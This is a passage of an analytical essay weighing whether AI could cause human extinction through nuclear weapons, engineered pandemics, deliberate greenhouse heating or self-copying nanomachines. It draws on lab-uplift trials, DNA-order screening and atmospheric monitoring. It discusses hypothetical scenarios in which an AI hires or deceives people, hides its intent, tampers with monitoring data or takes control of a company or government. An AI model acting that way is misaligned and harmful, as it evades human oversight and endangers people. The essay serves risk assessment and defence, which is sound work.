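In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), 118 countries voted for it, nine voted against and 44 abstained. Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The United States had already accepted the principle of human control, so a vote against the resolution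 does not prove that a government intends to automate its launches. But the resolution is not legally binding, and most of the countries it was aimed at rejected it.

Progress in 2026 was mainly verbal. The Tribune's *Universal, non-discriminatory and verifiable* reported that in October India told a UN committee it supports the principle that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons. Limits on AI in nuclear command were on the draft agenda for the November meeting of the American, Chinese and Russian presidents in Shenzhen, though Russia was wary of formal restrictions, according to Fakti's *China, Russia and the US Discuss AI Restrictions on Nuclear Arsenals*. On 19 November the three leaders declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin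 release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Newsbomb's *«Ένας πυρηνικός πόλεμος δεν πρέπει να διεξαχθεί»* (2026) printed the full declaration and noted that it does not mention AI.

On 4 December the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on the nuclear powers to keep their weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states had boycotted the conference, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article "U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations" (2026).

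The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026 without a replacement. The president of the UN General Assembly pointed out that this left the two countries with no binding limits for the first time since 1972 (UA.News, *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN*, 2026).

Even a binding promise to keep humans in control would rule out only launches by an AI itself, not launches ordered by a deceived leader. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that governments need to turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. Williams proposes that every nuclear-armed country carry out independent fail-safe reviews and extend them to AI. These reviews look for ways that weapons could be used by accident, by mistake or without authority. Reviewers could check whether officers can still see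 the raw sensor data and have time to disagree with the software.

The case of nuclear weapons therefore supports the sceptics' premise that AI would have to act through a known route in which people carry out the physical steps. It also supports RAND's view that this route would probably not lead to extinction. But it weakens the premise that needing people for those steps provides protection, because the crews who launch the missiles are supposed to obey orders. Any refusal has to come earlier, from a few officers and a leader with very little time to decide, and AI is beginning to supply the information they use.

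## Pandemics

A small physical act can start a pandemic because a pathogen, meaning a virus or organism that causes disease, copies itself inside the people it infects. A large nuclear war, by contrast, requires thousands of warheads and a government that owns them. If each infected person infected two others, the 33rd round of infections from a single case would exceed the world's population. Real outbreaks slow down long before that, as people become immune or avoid one another, but their effect can still be enormous compared with the act that started them.

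For this reason, many people on both sides of the debate worry about pandemics more than any other means of destruction. Vermeer doubted that AI could exterminate humanity, yet wrote in Scientific American that RAND's team considered pandemics a plausible extinction threat. Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, gave a biology laboratory as their example of where it might need a couple of human assistants. Governments and AI companies are also spending money to reduce the danger. In late 2026 the United Kingdom set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public funding and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Part of the lab's job is to make sure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon.

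RAND divided such an attack into broad stages, which The Sociable lists: acquiring materials, designing a pathogen, processing it, weaponizing it, deploying it, and following up against the survivors. Design is almost entirely information work. Acquisition is partly so, because materials can be ordered online, but they still have to be physically delivered. The remaining stages are mostly hands-on, although AI could give advice on any of them. The sceptics' case therefore depends on how hard the hands-on stages are and who would do them.

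### How many people would survive

RAND could not rule out extinction by pandemic, but it found that survivors would be a large obstacle. Vermeer thought people could probably design pathogens that killed nearly everyone they infected. But even a disease that infected all of humanity and killed 99.99% would leave about 800,000 survivors, enough to revive the species.

That calculation generously assumes that the disease reaches everybody. A slightly more general version is:

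survivors = N(1 − r × l)

Here N is the world's population, r is the share of people the disease infects, and l is its lethality, the share of infected people who die. With a population of 8.2 billion, a disease that infected 99% of people and killed 99.99% of those infected would leave about 83 million survivors, of whom only about 800,000 would have caught the disease and recovered.

| Share reached | Lethality | Survivors |
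|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.9% | 99.99% | 9 million |
| 99% | 99.99% | 83 million |
| 99% | 100% | 82 million |
| 90% | 99.99% | 821 million |

Once a disease kills 99.99% of the people it infects, making it deadlier adds far fewer deaths than infecting more people. If it reaches 99% of people, raising its lethality to 100% kills about 800,000 more, while raising its reach to 99.9% kills 74 million more. Even a disease that killed everyone it infected would have to reach all but one in 1.6 million people to leave only 5,000 survivors.

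The formula treats reach and lethality as separate, but people would try much harder to avoid a disease that killed nearly everyone than one that resembled a bad cold. Vermeer expected some communities would inevitably isolate themselves, and history suggests isolation can work. During the 1918 flu pandemic, the governor of American Samoa kept ships away, and the territory recorded no deaths from the disease. Nearby Western Samoa let an infected ship dock and lost about a fifth of its people. But isolation requires warning, which is one reason Vermeer recommends better surveillance for new outbreaks.

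The formula also leaves out deaths from causes other than the disease. If most farmers, drivers and power workers died, many people who had escaped infection would go hungry, and others would die of illnesses that hospitals now treat. The number of survivors could fall well below 83 million. Remote communities that already grew their own food would be less likely to die out this way, and they are also among the hardest for a disease to reach.

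RAND therefore thought that extinction would require finding and killing the isolated communities afterward, which is why the ability to run without human maintainers is one of the four it lists. People trying to cause extinction would face the same task, and would have to avoid dying of their own disease first.

A pandemic could cause a global catastrophe without any of this. A disease that reached a third of humanity and killed 1 in 50 of those infected would kill about 55 million people, which is well above the lower threshold for a global catastrophe, though well below a tenth of the population. The survivor formula gives reason to doubt that a pandemic would cause extinction, but not that one could kill this many people. The difficulty of making and releasing a pathogen therefore matters a great deal, even if nobody could ever complete the last stage.

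### A laboratory test with 153 novices

By early 2025, AI systems were answering difficult questions about laboratory work better than most specialists. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities. But nobody knew whether an untrained person could use such a system to do the laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public experiment on the question. Earlier hands-on studies were short or had at most ten participants. This one randomly divided 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could use AI. That group had the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that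 normally block dangerous biological questions.

The participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a well-equipped laboratory in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five harmless tasks that together resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no scientific instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

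Three of the five tasks formed the core of the process. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference is far too small to suggest that AI hurt performance. On the easiest core task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

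Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where values below 1 would mean that AI was a hindrance. So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of completing them, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time.

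In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts before the results came out. Hong and colleagues report that the forecasts averaged 27% completion with AI and 12% without it. The forecasters overestimated the novices in both groups and misjudged how much AI would help.

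Over the eight weeks, participants who had AI came to think it was less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource. Participants who used AI more did not do better on the task where the researchers could check this.

The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers in two months. It is weaker evidence on whether the participants who succeeded could have produced a dangerous virus. Hong and colleagues simplified some of the tasks, supplied the laboratory and materials, and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one project, all of which made the work easier than it would be for someone working in secret.

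### Why written tests and laboratory results diverge

AI helps novices a great deal with biology work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours of work. Those with AI were about four times as accurate. Experts using only the internet had also attempted four of the sets, and the novices with AI outperformed them on three.

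The AI often did even better without the novices. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives scores for the Virology Capabilities Test, which consists of 322 hard troubleshooting questions. About three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took. Novices with AI scored 28%, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61% alone, so the novices were apparently losing about half of what the AI could offer.

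Hong and colleagues suggest some reasons. Experts write the test questions and include the technical details a model needs to answer well. A beginner may not know which details matter or what to ask next, and is unlikely to notice a wrong answer. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine. Some skills are also hard to put into words. A video can show what healthy cells look like, or how to avoid contaminating a sample, much better than a paragraph can.

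Biologists call this sort of know-how tacit knowledge, and many people took the trial as proof that it protects against misuse. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, November 2026) offers another explanation, based on the participants' notebooks and conversations with AI. One task began with choices that a person could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination of choices that could have worked. Since 12 people succeeded, the success rate at the bench among those who had chosen correctly was 41%, not 21%. Poor lab technique therefore seems to explain fewer of the failures than the original count suggested.

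The higher figure may be too favourable, because people who made the right choices on the computer may also have been more careful at the bench. Still, the models often gave bad advice on the part of the work where they should have been most useful. Joe Torres, a co-author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that they would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez and colleagues found that models released in 2026 no longer made several of these mistakes and coped better with poorly written questions. They think a new trial might find a larger benefit.

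Two RAND researchers, Brent and McKelvey, had already argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) that safety assessments may create a false sense of security if they treat tacit knowledge as a dependable barrier. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) adds that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than beginners do, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. Half of the participants in the trial of 153 novices came from biological fields, and the trial's researchers found no sign that earlier experience of biology changed AI's effect on the one task where they checked. But they had excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on practice in the main techniques, so the trial provides little evidence about trained laboratory workers, whom an attacker would prefer to recruit.

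More recent tests suggest that AI still lacks some of an experienced researcher's judgement. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five AI agents the records of real drug discovery and genomics projects, up to a point where the laboratory had to decide what to do next. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had decided. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next experiment. A one-sentence hint was often enough to show that they had the necessary knowledge, so this weakness may not last. The scoring may also be a little harsh, since a laboratory's actual decision is not always the only good one.

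OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a test of 100 routine tasks that use raw experimental data. OpenAI built it because older tests rely on charts and images chosen for publication, whereas everyday laboratory work includes failed experiments, unclear images and contradictory observations. An AI that reads a clear chart correctly may still misread a poor photograph of a first attempt.

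### How developers rate the risk

In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. The changes were precautionary and do not show that the models provide such help. Hindustan Times reports that high scores on troubleshooting tests influenced the decisions. The laboratory trial has since given a reason to doubt that those scores translate directly into danger.

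Developers also run their own trials, usually without a laboratory. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one that the AI company Reflection ran to test whether releasing its model Beam would add to the risk from models already available. A small number of novices wrote plans for a hypothetical biological project using either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. Reflection acknowledges that the comparison was not statistically significant, and that without laboratory work it could not measure practical skill, access to materials or whether any of the plans would have worked. The company has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

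Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking what any safety test measured and which claims the result supports. A planning trial measures only plans. An attack requires a good plan, so a model that could not help with planning would be fairly safe, but a model that can help meets only the first of several conditions for being dangerous. The trial of 153 novices comes closer to measuring the actual danger, but the models it tested were more than a year old by the end of 2026, and no comparable result has been published for current models.

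All these tests measure how much an AI helps a person who is in charge. The argument about physical interfaces also covers the reverse case, in which an AI is in charge and needs people to do the physical work. If such an AI could hire a trained technician, it would not need a beginner to learn laboratory work in eight weeks. Its difficulty would be finding a technician who was willing to do the work or who would not realise what it was for.

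### Automated and remote laboratories

A laboratory run by machines might do the work without a technician. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory in Boston to find a cheaper way of making proteins. The model designed each round of experiments, software checked that the designs were sound and the equipment could run them, and robots ran them and sent back the measurements. Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of a standard test protein from $698 to $422 a gram. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* reports that people only prepared, loaded and unloaded supplies during the experiments.

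Scientists also chose the problem, set the goal and decided which part of it to give to GPT-5 before the experiments began, according to a Ginkgo co-founder interviewed in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026). The biggest improvement came in the third round, when GPT-5 gained access to the internet and data analysis tools. But the team improved two of the biological ingredients at the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from GPT-5.

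In March 2026 Ginkgo launched a service that lets scientists describe an experiment in ordinary language and get an immediate quote for having its robots run it, according to R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them*. An AI agent can write such a description as easily as a scientist can. Most of the industry is moving more slowly. In a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders, 54% saw AI delivering value in regulatory documents and only 1% in the laboratory.

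A remote laboratory removes the need for manual skill, the lack of which was the main obstacle in the trial of novices. Staff at the company that owns the robots can still ask who the customer is, examine the whole experiment before it starts and refuse the job. They are better placed to notice a problem than a freelance worker who sees one small part of a project. The laboratory can also do only the work that its instruments allow, and each of Ginkgo's automated carts holds a single instrument.

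Remote laboratories could strengthen the checkpoint if their owners check customers and experiments carefully, because a few companies would then oversee work otherwise spread across thousands of lab benches. But they could weaken it if the owners compete mainly on speed and price and let software approve the jobs, since work could then go ahead without anyone looking at it.

### Robots or hired hands

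RAND thought that an AI could carry out such an attack by itself only if capable, general-purpose robots were common, which they were not in 2026. The critics who objected to RAND's extinction test also object to this requirement, arguing that an AI could hire people for the physical steps or deceive them into helping. RAND itself accepts that various groups might plausibly be able to carry out an attack with a new pathogen in the future. If they can, people could probably do the same work for an AI.

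The critics are right that an AI would not strictly need robots to make or release a pathogen. But they underestimate how hard it would be to hire people to do the work. Trained biologists, like other skilled workers, are hard to keep from learning what their work is for, and they have colleagues who may ask questions. An AI that a research organisation already trusted to plan its experiments would avoid most of these difficulties.

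RAND's requirement is much more convincing for the last stage. After a pandemic had killed nearly everyone, an AI could not pay people to hunt down isolated communities, because money would be worthless and the people it might hire would be dead or in hiding. It could threaten survivors or lie to them, but they would have good reason to avoid strangers. Robots that could travel long distances and keep working without human mechanics would be the only dependable way to kill the remaining survivors. An AI might therefore need only a few human helpers to cause a pandemic that killed a large share of humanity, but it would probably need machines that do not yet exist to cause extinction.

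### Screening DNA orders

Many biologists buy DNA from companies that make it to order. A company can compare the requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins, and investigate the customer if it finds a match. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, calls these companies "the last checkpoint before a dangerous molecule exists". Most of the hands-on stages of causing a pandemic come after the DNA is made, so there are later chances to stop one, but screening orders has an advantage over most of them.

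Screening examines the order itself, which a courier carrying a sealed box cannot do. It can work whether a person or an AI wrote the order, and even if the customer is an employee who does not know what the material is for. An AI's persuasive skill is also much less useful against software that compares sequences than against a tired technician. When the software flags an order, the person reviewing it can see the evidence.

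For years, screening of DNA orders in the United States depended mainly on companies' willingness to do it. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, who runs a company that makes DNA, describes an industry group whose members follow a common procedure. Gammack calls the system useful but "largely an honor system" and wants government regulation, partly because screening costs money and a competitor that skips it may win the order. In June 2026, scientists, security experts and former White House officials signed a letter asking for mandatory screening, which GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) describes as a rare point of consensus.

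On 5 November the White House issued a policy on synthetic DNA, 15 months after the deadline the president had set. Anyone who receives federal money for life-sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen orders with software that the standards agency NIST has verified. They must also check their customers' identities, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules could lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

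NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees* supports these penalties but notes that the policy does not apply to privately funded buyers and that a future president could change it. Only Congress can extend the rules to the whole market. Both chambers were considering bills in late 2026, and the Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* would require the Commerce Department to write binding regulations. California was considering a similar law for companies in the state.

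Screening also has to work across borders, because DNA is easy to mail. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty. Foreign companies selling to American laboratories would have to meet the American standard, and might then apply it to all their customers.

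In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) set out what their organisation, the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, would count as success by 2030. More than 80% of companies would screen both orders and customers, and 90% would correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Malicious buyers would also be unable to find out which companies were least careful. If both targets were only just met and a buyer had to choose a company at random, a dangerous order would have roughly a 72% chance of being stopped (0.8 × 0.9). A failed order could also lead to an investigation, because it would leave a record with a name, a delivery address and a sequence.

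Screening purchases would hardly slow down a government with its own weapons programme, because it could make what it needed. For an individual or a small group, or for an AI working through people it had hired, buying materials may be the only stage at which an outsider can clearly see what they are doing. Sella Nevo's centre at RAND argues for several layers of protection, including restricted access to AI models and better detection of misuse, because no single safeguard can stop everyone. In 2025, would-be attackers' lack of laboratory skill was one of those layers, and it required no legislation. If better models and remote laboratories weaken that protection, checks on DNA orders and laboratory customers will have to compensate.

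## Climate change and deliberate heating of the planet

Changing the climate requires releasing millions of tonnes of gas, whereas one infected person could start a pandemic. AI might add to warming because running it takes electricity, much of which comes from coal and gas. It could also help or hinder governments and the public in responding to warming. Finally, it could assist somebody who wanted to make the Earth uninhabitable by releasing gases far more potent than carbon dioxide. Only this deliberate heating looks like a possible route to extinction, and it would require much more physical work than the other two.

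### The emissions from running AI

In 2023 Richards and colleagues called the emissions from training and running AI "minuscule" compared with those of the computing sector, let alone those of construction and transport, which together produce more than a third of the world's total. They expected AI to become dramatically more energy efficient and thought it unclear whether it would ever be among the largest emitters.

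Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Consumption at AI-focused centres grew by 50%. The agency expects the total for all data centres to reach 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3% of world demand. Efficiency has improved, as the essay predicted, with the energy needed for a given AI task falling at least tenfold each year. But people now use AI for more demanding work, and making a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer.

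Estimates of the resulting emissions differ. The IEA's 2025 figure was 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). The Straits Times' *Data centres emitting more CO2 than thought, study shows* reported that the insurer Allianz Trade estimated emissions at 286 million tonnes and AI's share of data centres' electricity at 15–20%. The table compares these figures with the 38.4 billion tonnes that the world emitted from fossil fuels in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Global CO2 emissions to drop 0.4% this year* (2026). The row for AI alone assumes that its electricity is as polluting as the rest of the data centres' supply.

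| Source of emissions | Million tonnes of CO2 a year | Share of the world's 2025 fossil emissions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone, 2025 | 27–57 | 0.07–0.15% |
| All data centres, IEA's 2025 figure | 180 | 0.5% |
| All data centres in 2025, Allianz Trade | 286 | 0.7% |
| All data centres in 2035, IEA projection | 350 | 0.9% |

The essay's comparison with the whole economy has therefore held up, but its comparison with the computing sector has not, because AI uses a fifth of data centres' electricity, which is not minuscule. Allianz Trade thinks that share could reach 40% by 2030. Biswas reports in *US, China lead AI expansion* that the IEA, in its latest annual report, expects data centre emissions to rise by 70% by 2030. By then, natural gas will supply about 60% of the electricity for AI data centres in the United States, and coal will supply about half of it in China.

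Data centres' share of emissions can matter even if it is below 1%, because yearly progress on emissions is also small. Scientists at the Global Carbon Budget, an annual count of the world's emissions, projected that fossil emissions would fall by 0.4% in 2026. That is 150 to 200 million tonnes, roughly the IEA's estimate of what all data centres emit in a year. But ten years of data centre emissions at the rate projected for 2035 would total 3.5 billion tonnes, about as much as the world emits in a month. The world's 2026 total is 43.3 billion tonnes, including deforestation and other changes in land use, according to Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables* (2026).

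AI could have a larger effect by making the economy grow faster. The IEA estimates that this growth could raise world energy demand in 2035 by 1–4%. If emissions rose in proportion, they would increase by 0.4 to 1.5 billion tonnes, more than data centres would emit. They might rise by less, because most of the extra growth would be in rich countries and in office work. The agency thinks energy policy and technology will affect emissions much more than either data centres or AI-driven growth.

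### Whether AI helps the response to warming

AI can also reduce emissions. It can detect methane leaks, help power grids use more wind and solar energy, and save around 10% of the energy that some buildings use for heating and cooling. According to the IEA's *AI and climate change*, wide adoption of existing applications could cut emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035, four times what data centres would emit in the agency's main projection. Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) noted that this would be about 5% of energy-related emissions, which the agency considered far less than the problem requires.

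The saving is a scenario, not a forecast. AI's energy use was growing faster than the adoption of AI-based climate tools in 2026, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. Energy companies told the IEA that their main obstacle was a lack of digital skills. AI's electricity use already produces emissions, while most of the savings depend on thousands of companies changing how they work.

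On the risk-factor account described earlier, AI might spread false information and polarise voters, making climate laws harder to pass. If it did, the added emissions could far exceed those from data centres. If the world were to cut its fossil emissions steadily from their present level to zero, starting a year later would add about 38 billion tonnes, which data centres would take 110 years to emit at their projected 2035 rate. Even a month's delay would add about as much as data centres would emit in nine years at that rate.

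It is much harder to say whether AI causes any delay. The experiments on persuasion found that AI can be convincing whether or not its claims are accurate, so it could presumably argue against climate science as fluently as for it. It might also correct people's mistakes about the climate, and it is unclear which effect would be larger. Companies and campaigners were spreading doubt about climate science decades before language models existed, so it would be hard to isolate AI's share of any delay. The projected fall in emissions in 2026 came from an oil shortage during the Iran war and from the growth of renewable energy and electric cars.

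Ordinary warming could kill many people, and Richards and colleagues call it a civilisational and "perhaps even existential" risk. Vermeer argued in Scientific American that warming would not cause human extinction even if AI accelerated it, because people would move to wherever they could still live, if necessary to the poles. Somebody would have to release a greenhouse gas much more potent than carbon dioxide to remove every refuge.

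### A few hundred million tonnes of gas

A greenhouse gas's global warming potential is the warming that a tonne of it causes over a set period, usually 100 years, relative to a tonne of carbon dioxide. A tonne of gas with a potential of 10,000 therefore causes as much warming over that period as 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Vermeer points out that industry can make very potent greenhouse gases on a large scale, and that they stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. RAND's team concluded that a few hundred million tonnes of these gases would make the entire Earth too hot for people to live on.

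The order of magnitude is credible. With a global warming potential of 10,000, 300 million tonnes would have the effect of 3 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or about 70 years of the world's emissions at the 2026 rate. It is harder to check whether that would leave no refuge, because the answer depends on how the climate behaves far outside any measured conditions.

Deliberately heating the planet with greenhouse gases is the clearest test of the claim that physical means limit what AI could do. On RAND's calculation, it would kill everyone, which nuclear weapons probably would not. The scenario needs no new physics, and chemists already know that the gases exist and how strongly they trap heat, so a superior intelligence would have little to discover. But somebody would have to manufacture all of the gas, and the quantity needed is enormous. By contrast, a virus multiplies without further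 help, and governments have already built the warheads for a nuclear war.

Vermeer compares the quantity with plastic, of which the world makes more than 400 million tonnes a year. The comparison shows that human industry can produce this much of a chemical product, but doing so takes an industry that grew over several decades, with factories all over the world, millions of workers who know what they are making, and customers who pay to keep it going.

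According to The Sociable, RAND listed three things an AI would need for this scenario: the objective of causing extinction, the ability to organise large-scale chemical manufacturing, and the ability to hide its intent, actions and their effects. The last two conflict. An AI could make the project less conspicuous by spreading it over more years, but it would then have to keep the secret for longer. The table shows this trade-off for 300 million tonnes, using an invented 10% chance each year that somebody discovers and stops the project.

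| Years of production | Output per year | Compared with 400 million tonnes of plastic | Chance of finishing undiscovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 million tonnes | 15% | 59% |
| 10 | 30 million tonnes | 7.5% | 35% |
| 30 | 10 million tonnes | 2.5% | 4% |
| 100 | 3 million tonnes | 0.75% | 0.003% |

A smaller operation would be harder to notice, so the lower rows probably understate the AI's chances. The upper rows greatly overstate them. Moving 30 million tonnes a year by road would take about 2,700 lorries a day, each carrying 30 tonnes, and 10% is a very low estimate of the chance that someone would inquire about them.

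The data centre boom illustrates how slowly heavy construction goes even when it is done openly. The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and most governments wanted them to build. They still ran short of memory chips, power equipment and grid connections, and the IEA expects shortages to last for years. The agency was tracking the construction of 93 AI data centres by satellite in September 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Large chemical plants would also be visible by satellite, but the images would not reveal what an owner intended to do with the product.

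### Whether monitoring would give enough warning

Scientists at stations around the world regularly measure industrial gases in the air, some at concentrations of a few parts per trillion. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of a banned ozone-destroying gas had begun to rise after 2012, although governments had reported almost no production. The increase was about 13,000 tonnes a year. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of it to eastern China. Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell sharply.

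Someone who released 30 million tonnes a year would emit more than 2,000 times as much as those producers. Spread evenly through the atmosphere, one year's release would make up about six parts per billion of the air by weight, so scientists would be very likely to notice it. But the gas already released would stay in the air for centuries. Detection was also slow in the ozone case, where more than five years passed between the start of the increase and the report in *Nature*. Scientists should find a far larger release much sooner, but governments would still have to identify the source and shut it down.

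An AI might try to avoid detection by storing the gas and releasing it all at the end, which is how The Sociable describes RAND's scenario. The store would have to hold as much as a thousand of the largest oil tankers and leak very little. If a project made 30 million tonnes a year and 0.1% leaked, 30,000 tonnes would escape each year, more than twice the increase that Montzka's team detected. Atmospheric monitoring would therefore probably reveal the project long before it was complete. An AI could not remove the leaked gas from the air by persuading or bribing people, but it could tamper with the data or mislead the people who interpret them. However, several countries take their own measurements, so it would have to deceive all of them for years.

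### If an AI controlled a company or a government

Persuasion is poorly suited to a project that lasts for years. The effects of a conversation with an AI had mostly faded when researchers checked five to ten months later, and new workers, inspectors and neighbours would keep arriving. Ordinary employment would work better. An AI would not need to lie to workers at a chemical plant about what they were making if they believed somebody had a use for it. Sales, storage and accounting staff would be harder to satisfy, because the plant would be filling tanks year after year with a product that hardly anyone bought.

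*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* suggests that an AI could hack banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hire people for whatever it needed. Stolen money might pay for couriers, but making 300 million tonnes of the gas would cost far more. At an invented price of $2,000 a tonne, the total would be $600 billion. An AI in charge of one of the world's richest companies could perhaps raise that over a decade, and it would have factories, suppliers and lawyers. But auditors, tax authorities and shareholders would want to know why the company was spending so much on something that earned nothing.

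Controlling a government would help the AI more, because a state can keep inspectors out and punish employees who talk. But the gas would still spread into other countries' air, and once foreign scientists had traced it, the plan would depend on whether the country could withstand sanctions or an attack on its factories. These cases suggest why RAND's team found it unclear how AI would be instrumental in deliberate heating. A determined government would need the same factories and just as many years even if it had AI, and an AI without a government would need to acquire something much like one.

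RAND also concluded that nobody could heat the planet this much by accident, because the emitter would have to hide the project from observers. But secrecy is necessary only if the observers would stop the emissions once they knew. People have known for decades that carbon dioxide warms the planet, and they measure it precisely, yet they still emit more than 38 billion tonnes a year from fossil fuels because they want what the fuels provide. In September 2026 the United Nations declared that the world would, within years, miss its long-term target of limiting warming to 1.5°C. If people had already lost control of an economy run by AI, and that economy released potent greenhouse gases as a by-product of something profitable, the heating would require neither secrecy nor any intent to kill.

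That route depends on people having lost control. While people remain in control, the potent gases should be easier to restrict than carbon dioxide, because far fewer companies make them and far fewer people depend on them. Governments have already phased out most production of ozone-destroying gases under a 1987 treaty. Vermeer recommends restricting globe-heating chemicals as one way to reduce the risk of extinction, whether or not AI is involved.

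## Whether AI would need new science or technology

Nuclear war, an engineered pandemic and deliberate heating are routes that people have already thought of. Sceptics who rely on such a list also need a reason to think that an AI could not add to it, and the usual reason is that even a superintelligence has to obey the laws of physics. How much this rules out depends on what an AI would need for a new route. It might need:

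- laws or effects of nature that nobody has discovered;
- technology that nobody has built, although known laws permit it;
- a new use for something that already exists.

The atomic bomb at first required new science, then only new engineering, and later neither. In 1930 nobody could have designed one, because physicists had not yet discovered the neutron or nuclear fission. By the end of 1939 they knew about both, and the bomb had become an engineering problem. After 1945 a government that owned bombs could use them without inventing anything.

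Another discovery like fission is much less likely now, because physicists have thoroughly tested the laws that govern ordinary matter. It is therefore reasonable to doubt that an AI would find new physics to use as a weapon.

### Yudkowsky's scenario

In 2022 Yudkowsky argued that a powerful enough mind with almost any connection to the outside world could soon do without human infrastructure. *One does not simply replace the humans* quotes this claim and his example, in which an AI orders proteins online and gets an unwitting person to mix them. The proteins form a microscopic factory, which builds machines that copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air. The machines then spread around the world and kill everyone.

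This scenario belongs to the second group, because it requires new technology but no new scientific laws. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that algae already use sunlight to copy themselves in less than a day. Inside each cell, machines called ribosomes assemble proteins by following genetic instructions. Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers could do far better than evolution, which works through small changes that must each be useful immediately. Aircraft, for example, carry 10,000 times as much as the strongest birds. Proteins also hold their shape mostly through weak forces, whereas strong bonds connect every atom in a diamond.

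Some of these comparisons favour the machines too much. *Re: Yudkowsky on biological materials* argues that there are several kinds of strength, and that some materials made of proteins withstand impacts better than a large diamond crystal. *Grey goo is unlikely* adds that a shortage of materials would limit how much a machine made largely of something rare could copy itself. Even the growth of algae is often limited by the supply of iron. If anyone could build a machine from the elements in air, it would avoid that shortage.

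These objections are about engineering. The scenario does not depend on AI discovering new physics, so a critic needs to show that no such machine could work, or that an AI could not develop one before people stopped it.

### Drexler and Smalley

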